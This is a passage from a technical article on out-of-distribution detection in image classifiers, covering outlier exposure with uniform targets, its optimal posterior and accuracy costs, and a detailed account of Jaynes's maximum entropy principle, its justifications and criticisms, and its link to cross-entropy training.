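The second term is smallest when entropy is largest, but it isn't the negative of entropy, and the difference affects training. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier 0.999 for one class and splits the rest evenly. The derivative of the second term with respect to the top logit is $0.999 - 0.1 = 0.899$, which pushes the output strongly towards being flatter. The corresponding derivative of entropy has a magnitude of only about 0.009, because near certainty entropy changes very little as the logits change. Maximizing entropy directly would therefore have almost no effect on the most confident errors.

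In Dhamija and colleagues' digit classifier, with handwritten letters as outliers, the loss raised the average entropy of unknown images from 0.318 to 1.984 nats, while the average for digits rose only from 0.015 to 0.050. The average length of the feature vectors for unknown images fell from 32 to 1.5. At the threshold that let through 1% of Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 96% of the digits, up from 8%. A second loss, Objectosphere, also penalizes long feature vectors for outliers and short ones for familiar inputs. It raised the entropy of unknown images slightly further, to 2.031.

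### The choice of outliers

Lee and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on which outliers they used. The table gives TNR@TPR95, the share of unfamiliar images detected. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and LSUN contains images of scenes.

| Classifier | Outliers in training | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
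| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |

The house-number classifier trained to reject photographs of objects also learned to reject other photographs, but the CIFAR-10 classifier trained to reject house numbers learned to reject only house numbers. Similarly, Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier on letters helped it to reject photographs, but training it on photographs did not help it to reject letters.

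Both results suggest that outliers help most when they are close to the familiar data. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the classifier stayed confident in wide areas around the clusters. When they packed 100 outliers into a smaller square around the clusters, it was confident only within the clusters and gave uniform predictions even far outside the square. For images, they trained a second network to generate outliers alongside the classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes these images as lying on the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data. Training with them raised the share of LSUN scenes that the CIFAR-10 classifier detected from 14.0% to 39.1%.

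A large and varied collection of real images works better still, though mainly for images that look very different from the training data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with almost nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. The table gives FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, so lower is better:

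| Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% |
| Assorted small web images | 53.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% |

For CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10 except in their classes, the improvement was only 6 points. In the reverse test, with a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, outlier exposure made detection slightly worse, raising FPR@95 from 80.6% to 84.6%.

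### The best possible output

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which posterior minimizes the loss with uniform targets. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of familiar training inputs at $x$, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of outliers. Among familiar inputs at $x$, a share $p(y\mid x)$ has the label $y$. The input's contribution to the expected loss is then

$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\ln\hat p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_{y}\frac{1}{K}\ln\hat p(y\mid x)$$

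Now define the weighted probability that the input is familiar:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Dividing the contribution by $p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$, which doesn't depend on the classifier, gives

$$-\sum_{y}\Bigl[w(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{1-w(x)}{K}\Bigr]\ln\hat p(y\mid x)$$

The terms in square brackets are non-negative and sum to one over the classes, so they form a distribution of their own. The whole expression is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the posterior. It equals the distribution's entropy, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are the same. The best posterior is therefore

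$$\hat p(y\mid x) = w(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{1-w(x)}{K}$$

This is a mixture of the correct prediction for a familiar input and the uniform distribution, and it shifts towards the uniform distribution as the input becomes more likely to be an outlier. With ten classes and a label that would be certain if the input were familiar, the results are:

| $w(x)$ | Top class | Each other class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
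| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.27 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Entropy would rank inputs exactly by how likely they are to be outliers if every familiar input's label were certain, but some labels are not. An input that is definitely familiar ($w = 1$) but equally likely to belong to either of two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Entropy therefore ranks it as less familiar than the input with $w = 0.9$, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats. An input whose label is certain would reach 0.69 nats only if $w$ fell to about 0.85.

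In the extreme case, the posterior carries no information about $w$. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of a one-euro coin, trained with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct posterior for that side is uniform, as it is for a poker chip. No score computed from the posterior can separate the coin from the chip, but an extra output trained to estimate $w$ directly could do so easily.

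Networks with such an extra output for $w$ had an average FPR@95 of 18.9% over five combinations of training data and outliers, compared with 19.5% for outlier exposure and 60.8% for ordinary training. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from showing the network outliers, whether or not it learned to give them high entropy.

The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited training data. It is also undefined for inputs that appear in neither the familiar data nor the outliers, because $w$ is then zero divided by zero. The network's predictions for such inputs depend on what it learned from other inputs, so the choice of outliers matters a great deal.

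### Mixed images and mixed logits

Later variants fill some of this gap by training on inputs between the two sources. In MixOE, a training image might combine 70% bird photograph with 30% outlier, and its target mixes the bird's label with the uniform distribution in the same proportions. With ten classes, the target is 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others, which is the best posterior for $w = 0.7$.

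Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blended the logits of the two images instead of their pixels. They tested both methods on birds, aircraft and butterflies, with some classes held out as unfamiliar data. At the standard setting, blending logits worked less well than MixOE on birds, with an FPR@95 of 12.8% against 3.5%.

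They then added a penalty for any difference between the blended logits and the logits of the blended image, so that the output would change smoothly from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. This reduced FPR@95 on birds to 0.8% for blended logits and 0.4% for MixOE, but MixOE's accuracy at naming the familiar birds fell from 84.9% to 79.6%. On aircraft, however, the penalty improved both detection and accuracy.

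### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues looked for a similar drawback under changed conditions. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, repeating each with three random seeds. For outlier exposure, they used natural images from TIN-597 as outliers and a weight of 0.5. It improved detection on most of the six sets of new classes, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not help with MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the natural images used as outliers.

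They also tested both networks on three sets of images that showed the trained classes under other conditions. Two sets came from other collections, and the third was CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it. The two teams used different outliers and training settings, so the size of the drop may depend on these choices.

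The formula for the best posterior adds the same amount, $(1-w)/K$, to every class, so the most probable class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same as long as $w$ is above zero. But a foggy picture of a truck may be so rare in the training data that $w$ is close to zero. All ten probabilities are then nearly equal, and a small error in the network can make the wrong class the most probable.

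## What the maximum entropy principle says

The maximum entropy principle is a rule from statistical physics that one should adopt the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among all those that agree with what one knows. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) as a way to assign probabilities when information is incomplete. The reasoning behind uniform targets is a special case of this rule, in which someone who knows nothing about a label should spread probability evenly over the possibilities.

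The information must be testable. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls information testable if there is a procedure that determines, for any proposed distribution, whether the distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is that a man called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. This may be relevant, but no calculation can determine whether a given distribution agrees with it.

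Most applications use known averages. Suppose a quantity has $n$ possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and a function that takes the value $f_i$ for outcome $i$ has the known average $F$. The principle then selects the distribution that solves

$$\text{maximize } -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i f_i = F$$

The two conditions on the right are the constraints.

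### The exponential form

Lagrange's method solves such problems by adding each constraint to the quantity to be maximized, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier. With multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$, this gives

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \mu\Bigl(\sum_i p_i - 1\Bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_i p_i f_i - F\Bigr)$$

At the maximum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each $p_i$ is zero:

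$$-\ln p_i - 1 + \mu + \lambda f_i = 0$$

Therefore $p_i = e^{\mu-1}e^{\lambda f_i}$. The first factor is the same for every outcome, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one determines it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda f_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda f_j}$$

The other multiplier, $\lambda$, takes whatever value makes the average of $f$ equal to $F$. Such a value exists as long as $F$ lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of $f$, though finding it usually takes a computer. If several averages are known, each has its own multiplier, and the exponent becomes $\lambda_1 f_{1,i} + \lambda_2 f_{2,i} + \dots$

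The solution is unique. If two different distributions met the constraints and tied for the greatest entropy, an equal mixture of them would also meet the constraints and have more entropy.

### Jaynes's die

Jaynes illustrated the principle with a die that has been rolled many times. We are told only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next roll.

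Here $f_i$ is just the number of spots, so each face is more probable than the one before it by the same factor, $e^\lambda$. An average of 4.5 requires $\lambda = 0.371$, which makes the factor 1.449:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The maximum entropy distribution for a die that averages 4.5 has an entropy of 1.61 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Many other distributions also average 4.5. One that gives a quarter each to 3, 4, 5 and 6 has an entropy of 1.39, and one that gives half each to 4 and 5 has an entropy of 0.69. Both rule out ones and twos, although the reported average gives no reason to do so.

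### No constraints, and a reference distribution

If the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, the term with $\lambda$ disappears and every outcome gets the same probability, $1/n$. This is the old principle of indifference, under which outcomes are equally probable if there is no reason to prefer any of them.

Sometimes there is already a reason to prefer some outcomes. The information then consists of a reference distribution $m$ plus any constraints, and the generalized rule is to choose the distribution that meets the constraints and is closest to $m$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

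$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad p_i = \frac{m_i\,e^{\lambda f_i}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{\lambda f_j}}$$

When the reference $m$ is uniform, this is the same as maximizing entropy. With no constraint, the answer is $m$ itself, so someone who expects 90% cats and 10% dogs and learns nothing more should stay at 90% and 10%. That distribution has an entropy of 0.33 nats, less than half the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes.

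### Adding no unsupported information

Jaynes originally justified the maximum entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other distribution that fits the known average has lower entropy, so it is more definite than it needs to be.

This assumes that entropy is the right measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Jaynes relied on Claude Shannon's theorem that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a few natural conditions. But the theorem only concerns how to measure uncertainty, so the conclusion that one should maximize it needs a further argument.

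Maximizing a different measure of spread can give a different distribution. Collision entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 2, is also highest for the uniform distribution. For a die with an average of 4.5, maximizing it gives probabilities that rise linearly from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, whereas maximizing Shannon entropy gives 0.054 for a one. Both distributions match the reported average, so choosing Shannon entropy requires a further argument.

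### Counting the ways

Jaynes gives an argument in which entropy comes out of the calculation instead of going into it. Suppose the die is rolled $M$ times and face $i$ comes up $m_i$ times. The number of different sequences of rolls that produce these counts is

$$W = \frac{M!}{m_1!\,m_2!\cdots m_6!}$$

The table compares three sets of counts for 20 rolls, each with an average of 4.5:

| Counts of faces 1 to 6 | Number of sequences |
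|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 | 184,756 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 11.7 billion |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 167.6 billion |

The counts in the last row are the maximum entropy probabilities multiplied by 20 and rounded. As $M$ grows, $(\ln W)/M$ approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies, by Stirling's approximation for factorials. The frequencies that can arise in the most ways are therefore those with the greatest entropy. If two sets of frequencies have entropies $H$ and $H'$, the ratio of their numbers of sequences grows roughly as $e^{M(H-H')}$. With 1,000 rolls, the maximum entropy frequencies can arise in more than $10^{90}$ times as many ways as equal shares of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

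The count gives every sequence the same weight, which is right for a fair die. But the chance that a fair die averages 4.5 or more over 1,000 rolls is less than one in $10^{77}$. The reported average is therefore strong evidence that the die is loaded, and for a loaded die some sequences are more likely than others. Weighting the sequences by a reference distribution leads to minimizing relative entropy instead of maximizing entropy, but that distribution has to come from outside the counting argument. Jaynes claims only that the maximum entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely to appear if the calculation includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment.

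### Consistency axioms

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson took another approach. They wrote down conditions that any consistent method of inference should meet and asked which methods meet them. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five:

- Uniqueness: the method gives exactly one answer.
- Permutation invariance: the order in which one lists the outcomes makes no difference.
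- Subset independence: one can treat separate groups of outcomes one at a time or all together, with the same result.
- System independence: given separate information about two separate systems, one can treat them one at a time or jointly, with the same result.
- Maximality: without any information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that the only qualifying method is to maximize Shannon entropy or, with a reference distribution, to minimize relative entropy. They later found an error in the case of discrete outcomes, such as the faces of a die. They corrected it in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy…"* (Johnson and Shore, 1983) by adding the axiom that an estimate stays the same if new information already agrees with it.

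The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, went further and concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Jizba and Korbel restate his theorem: a method satisfies the five conditions if and only if it maximizes

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

for some $q > 0$. This selects the same distribution as the Rényi entropy of order $q$, and Shannon entropy is only the case where $q$ approaches 1. The original proof singled it out by using a stronger condition than system independence, namely that separate information about two systems must always lead to statistically independent probabilities.

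An example with just two towns shows the effect of the stronger condition. We know only that each town has a 70% chance of rain tomorrow.

| | Rain in both | Only in the first | Only in the second | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Rényi entropy of order 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Both rows give each town a 70% chance of rain. In the first row, rain in one town is independent of rain in the other. In the second, rain in one town lowers the chance of rain in the other to 64%, and dry weather in one raises it to 83%.

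Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about a connection differs from knowing there is none. Jaynes had argued that one should not assume correlations without information about them, because correlations reduce the entropy of the joint distribution. That argument already uses Shannon entropy, so it cannot settle the choice. For the two towns, however, the second row describes a specific link between their weather that the forecasts do not support, so the stronger condition is reasonable there, even though it is an extra assumption.

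The condition is less reasonable for systems whose parts are known to interact strongly. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, show that it implies the effective number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. They recommend other entropies for systems in ecology and economics where this number grows slower or faster than exponentially.

### The smallest worst-case loss

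A later justification uses a game instead of the idea of uninformativeness. A forecaster announces a distribution $q$. An opponent, usually called Nature, then picks the true distribution $P$ from those that meet the constraints. If outcome $i$ occurs, the forecaster loses $-\ln q_i$, the same logarithmic loss that appears in cross-entropy. The forecaster's goal is to choose the $q$ that makes the worst-case expected loss as small as possible.

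The answer is the maximum entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace the result to Flemming Topsøe's work of 1979. For known averages, the proof needs only the exponential form. If the forecaster announces $p^*_i = e^{\lambda f_i}/Z$, the loss for outcome $i$ is $\ln Z - \lambda f_i$. Under any true distribution that has the required average, the expected loss is

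$$\sum_i P_i\,(\ln Z - \lambda f_i) = \ln Z - \lambda F$$

If the forecaster announces $p^*$, the expected loss is the same whichever distribution Nature picks. Since Nature could pick $p^*$ itself, that loss equals the entropy of $p^*$. If the forecaster announces some other $q$ and Nature picks $p^*$, the expected loss is the entropy of $p^*$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p^*$, which is positive. Every announcement other than $p^*$ therefore has a larger worst-case loss.

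The table gives the expected loss in nats for three announcements about the die. Each column represents a true die with an average roll of 4.5.

| Announced distribution | Half fours, half fives | 30% ones, 70% sixes | Maximum entropy die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Uniform | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 50% six, 10% each other face | 2.30 | 1.18 | 1.74 |

The last announcement also has an average of 4.5. It does better than maximum entropy if the die shows only ones and sixes, but much worse if it shows only fours and fives. The uniform announcement is also safe, but its loss is 0.18 nats higher than that of maximum entropy on every die with this average, because it doesn't use the reported average.

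This is the most exact of the justifications because it specifies what the forecaster gains and under what conditions. The true distribution must meet the constraints, the forecaster must care about the worst case, and the loss must be logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses, each with its own kind of entropy. For the Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, the entropy to maximize is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Maximizing this gives the same distribution as maximizing collision entropy, so under the Brier score the safest probabilities to announce for the die are the straight-line ones. Part of the dispute between Shannon and Rényi entropy is therefore about which errors matter most.

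Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether anyone should follow the principle, and they warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems. Someone with good reason to think the die favours sixes would do badly on average if they guarded equally against every other possibility.

### Dependence on how outcomes are divided

Suppose we know only that an animal is either a cat or a dog. Maximum entropy gives "dog" a probability of 1/2. Now suppose every dog in question is either a poodle or a terrier, and someone lists the outcomes as cat, poodle and terrier. Each outcome now gets 1/3, so "dog" has a probability of 2/3. The probability changed only because the outcomes were listed differently, since nobody learned anything about the animal.

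Permutation invariance concerns only the order of outcomes on a list, so it does not stop the answer from depending on which list is used. A reference distribution removes that dependence. If it assigns 1/2 to cat and 1/4 to each of the two dog breeds, the probability of "dog" is 1/2 under either list. But the principle cannot supply this reference distribution, and someone who starts from 1/3 for each outcome can apply it just as correctly.

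Continuous quantities have no natural list of possibilities. Suppose the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side gives a probability of 0.5 that it is shorter than 1.5 centimetres. The volume is then between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a uniform distribution over the volume gives the same event a probability of 0.34.

Jaynes recognized this problem. For continuous quantities, he replaced entropy with

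$$-\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

which has the same value whichever variable describes the cube. He acknowledged that the answer then depends on $m(x)$, which, apart from a constant factor, is the distribution that describes complete ignorance.

He proposed finding $m$ by looking for changes that leave the problem the same. Suppose two observers want to estimate the rate of some random event, such as a radioactive decay, and their watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both are in the same state of knowledge, so they should use the same formula for their prior, the distribution they hold before seeing any data. The only density that keeps its form when the unit of time changes is proportional to one divided by the rate.

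This works when the problem has a clear symmetry, but it requires knowing which changes make no difference. For the animal, someone might treat cats and dogs as interchangeable, or all three kinds of animal, and these two views lead back to 1/2 and 2/3. Jaynes writes that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to determine a distribution until one specifies such changes.

### Conflict with Bayesian conditioning

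In Bayesian statistics, someone who learns that an event has occurred updates by conditioning. Outcomes that the event rules out get probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Minimum relative entropy gives the same answer in this case. If a fair die is known to have landed on an even number, both methods give probability 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6.

The methods can give different results when the information is an average. In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published an objection that the die can illustrate. Before hearing any average, someone who uses maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/3 to the next roll being a one or a six. After hearing that the average is 4.5, they assign it 0.054 + 0.347, or about 0.40. An average of 2.5 gives the mirror image of the same distribution, so the probability is again about 0.40. Every average except 3.5 raises the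 probability above 1/3.

That is impossible for a Bayesian who updates by conditioning. Their probability before hearing the average must equal the probability they expect to have afterwards, because the prior is an average over everything they might learn. If every average other than 3.5 would raise the probability, they can be consistent only by being certain in advance that the average will be 3.5. Someone who professes to know nothing about the die has little basis for that certainty.

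Defenders reply that "the average is 4.5" is a condition on the probabilities themselves, not an event like "the die landed on an even number". So one need not have assigned it a probability beforehand, and conditioning does not apply. This answers the objection when the constraint is given as a condition on probabilities, but it is less convincing when the average comes from actual rolls, because those rolls are ordinary events.

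Uffink (1996) traces the problem to how data are turned into a constraint. Users of the principle usually set the expected value equal to the observed average, but this is a separate rule that needs its own justification, and other rules lead to very different probabilities. The usual rule assigns the same probabilities to a die that has shown a four and a five as to one that has averaged 4.5 over 10,000 rolls, although two rolls provide very little evidence about a die. Uffink argues that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the choice of rule.

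The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a related problem in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in a region that is half Blue territory and half Red. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then learns by radio that, if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is 3/4. This seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red territory, so many people expect the probability that she is in Blue territory to stay at 1/2.

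Minimum relative entropy raises the probability of Blue to 0.53. The message requires an uneven split within Red territory, which lowers the entropy there, while the split within Blue can stay even, so moving some probability to Blue increases the total entropy. As with the die, the direction of the change is predictable, because any value in the message except 1/2 would raise the probability of Blue. For example, a value of 1/4 instead of 3/4 would also have raised it to 0.53.

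The rise in the probability of Blue makes sense in the extreme case, where the message says that if she is in Red, she is certainly in the headquarters area. That rules out one of the four quarters. Conditioning leaves three equally likely quarters, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3, and minimum relative entropy gives the same answer. A small rise for a weaker message is therefore less strange than it first appears. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* also defends the maximum entropy answer and argues that opponents misapply assumptions about independence.

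To update by conditioning, Judy would need to know how likely headquarters was to send this message for each place she might be, and the story does not give those probabilities. Minimum relative entropy is attractive in practice because it gives an answer without them, but that answer can differ from what she would conclude if she knew how the message came about. The worst-case result does not remove this conflict, and Grünwald and Dawid write that the conflict also arises for their generalized entropies.

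### A recommendation about belief

The principle is a rule for choosing probabilities based on the available information. Jaynes wrote that the resulting estimates are the best available "whether or not the results agree with experiment". A die's actual frequencies depend on its shape and weight, so they can differ from these estimates.

Jaynes illustrated the difference with two observers, Mr. A and Mr. B. Suppose Mr. A knows only that the die averages 4.5, while Mr. B also knows that half of all rolls are sixes. Maximum entropy leads Mr. A to expect 35% sixes, and Mr. B to expect 50% sixes and 10% of each other face. Mr. B's distribution has an entropy of 1.50 nats, compared with 1.61 for Mr. A's. Both have applied the principle correctly, but the die will not behave as Mr. A expects. It may not behave as Mr. B expects either, because there may be other facts he doesn't know, such as a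 flaw that makes twos more common than threes.

The principle can still reliably predict some quantities. Jaynes's condition is that the maximum entropy distribution must be sharply peaked for the quantity being predicted. A gas has so many particles that the relative spread of quantities such as pressure is typically around $10^{-12}$. The distribution for one roll of a die is not sharply peaked, since the most probable face has a probability of only 0.35.

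A failed prediction can also reveal a missing constraint. At the end of the nineteenth century, the distribution that Willard Gibbs had derived from a known average energy gave the wrong heat capacities and predicted more entropy than real systems had. In Jaynes's account, the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a central idea of quantum theory that physicists discovered later.

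A person or computer program told only that a die's rolls average 4.5 can still report a 50% chance of a six. That report goes beyond the information by Jaynes's standard, but the standard does not prevent it. Reported probabilities will be those of maximum entropy only if the procedure that produces them performs the maximization or an equivalent calculation, with the same outcomes, reference distribution and constraints.

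## What the principle implies for a classifier's predictions

Networks trained with cross-entropy usually give almost all the probability to one class. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that such low-entropy predictions are "in frontal disagreement with the maximum entropy principle", and partly for this reason they propose a different training loss, IsoMax. But the principle maximizes entropy only among distributions that satisfy the constraints, and if the constraints are tight enough, even the highest-entropy distribution is confident. For a classifier with fixed features, cross-entropy training gives the same predictions as maximizing entropy under constraints taken from the training data.

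### Cross-entropy training as entropy maximization

*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) applies the maximum entropy principle to language tasks, such as choosing a French translation for the English word "in". The model must match a sample of an expert translator's work in how often particular contexts and translations occur together.

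The same method applies to an image classifier. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training images, $y_n$ the label of image $n$, and $h(x)$ the feature vector. The principle chooses the posteriors with the greatest average entropy over the training images, subject to this constraint for each class $k$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(k\mid x_n)\,h(x_n) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,y_n=k} h(x_n)$$

Suppose one feature measures how pointed an animal's ears are. For the class "cat", the right side adds up this feature over the photographs labelled "cat". This total must equal the left side, which adds up the feature over all photographs, each weighted by its predicted probability of being a cat.

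Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier. Let the vector $v_k$ hold the multipliers for class $k$, and let $\mu_n$ be the multiplier that makes the probabilities for image $n$ sum to one. At the maximum,

$$-\ln p(k\mid x_n) - 1 + \mu_n + v_k\cdot h(x_n) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(k\mid x_n) = \frac{e^{v_k\cdot h(x_n)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot h(x_n)}}$$

This is the softmax, and the multipliers are the weights of the last layer. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone:

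$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Bigl[\ln\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot h(x_n)} - v_{y_n}\cdot h(x_n)\Bigr] = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

The right side is the average cross-entropy loss, and the correct multipliers are those that minimize it. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v_k$ is the left side of the constraint minus the right side, so the derivatives are all zero exactly when the constraints hold. The average loss on the training images then equals the average entropy of their posteriors.

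Suppose we have 100 photographs, each of a cat or a dog. Of the 60 animals with pointed ears, 45 are cats. Of the 40 without, 10 are cats. The ear feature is 1 for pointed ears and 0 otherwise.

| Features | Probability of cat, pointed ears | Probability of cat, other ears | Average entropy and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Ears and a constant | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

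With the ear feature alone, no constraint applies to animals without pointed ears, so the classifier gives them even odds. Adding a constant feature, which acts as the constant that most networks add to each logit, requires the average probability of "cat" to equal the overall share of cats, 55%. This extra constraint lowers the entropy.

### Why the predictions become nearly certain

Now suppose that all 60 animals with pointed ears are cats and all the others are dogs. The constraints then require a probability of exactly 1 for "cat" whenever the ears are pointed. A softmax can only approach 1, so its weights grow without limit. Berger and colleagues note that the maximum entropy model in this case is a limit of softmax models.

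The same happens whenever the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights gives the correct class the largest logit on every training image. Multiplying the constraint for each class by its vector from this set and adding the results shows that the average logit under the classifier's posteriors must equal the average logit of the correct classes. Since the correct class always has the largest logit, the two averages can be equal only if the correct class has all the probability on every training image. Only one distribution satisfies the constraints, and its entropy is zero, so under these constraints the maximum entropy principle itself leads to near-certainty on separable training data.

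*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the length of a linear classifier's weight vector, without regularization, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Doubling the length reached after a thousand steps therefore takes about a million steps. Meanwhile, the vector's direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the classes. *Position* (2026) describes an extension of this result to some deep networks, along with experiments on digits and CIFAR in which the margin kept growing after the network had classified every training image correctly.

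Longer weight vectors also affect predictions on unfamiliar images, because doubling all the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature. Doubling the logits reduces the entropy from 0.27 to 0.02 nats for the cat photograph (logits of 4, 1 and 0) and from 1.04 to 0.89 nats for the airplane (logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2). In practice, the weights stay finite because training stops after finitely many steps and most developers add a penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, the feature totals match only approximately.

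The derivation above takes the features as fixed, but a deep network also learns them. For any given features, the lowest possible loss equals the highest entropy that the constraints allow. Training then adjusts the features to make this entropy as small as possible. In the example, a feature that perfectly separated cats from dogs would reduce it from 0.56 to 0. This part of training lowers entropy without violating the principle, because, as Berger and colleagues point out, the principle only combines constraints into a model and does not determine which features to use.

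The labels add to the problem because a picture that could equally well show a dog or a fox usually gets only one of the two labels. If many such pictures had the same features, predictions that satisfy the constraints would give even odds. If the features distinguish every picture, satisfying the constraints requires certainty about each label, even where the choice was arbitrary. This resembles Uffink's objection about the die, since using these constraints means treating a small sample as exact knowledge.

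### Images outside the training data

Both the entropy and the constraints are averages over training images. The posterior for an airplane appears in neither, so maximizing the entropy does not determine it. The classifier's prediction for the airplane comes from applying the softmax formula to an image that was not used to derive it.

The prediction for an unfamiliar input can be far from uniform. In the classifier with only the ear feature, "cat" has a weight of ln 3 and "dog" has a weight of zero. If an unfamiliar image produced an ear value of 3, outside the training range of 0 to 1, the odds for "cat" would be 27 to 1. The posterior would be (0.96, 0.04), with an entropy of 0.15 nats, whereas no training photograph had an entropy below 0.56 nats.

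A different version of the problem does produce caution. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, maximize entropy over the images expected at test time, while still taking the constraints from the training data. The solution is

$$p(k\mid x) \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}\; v_k\cdot h(x)\Bigr)$$

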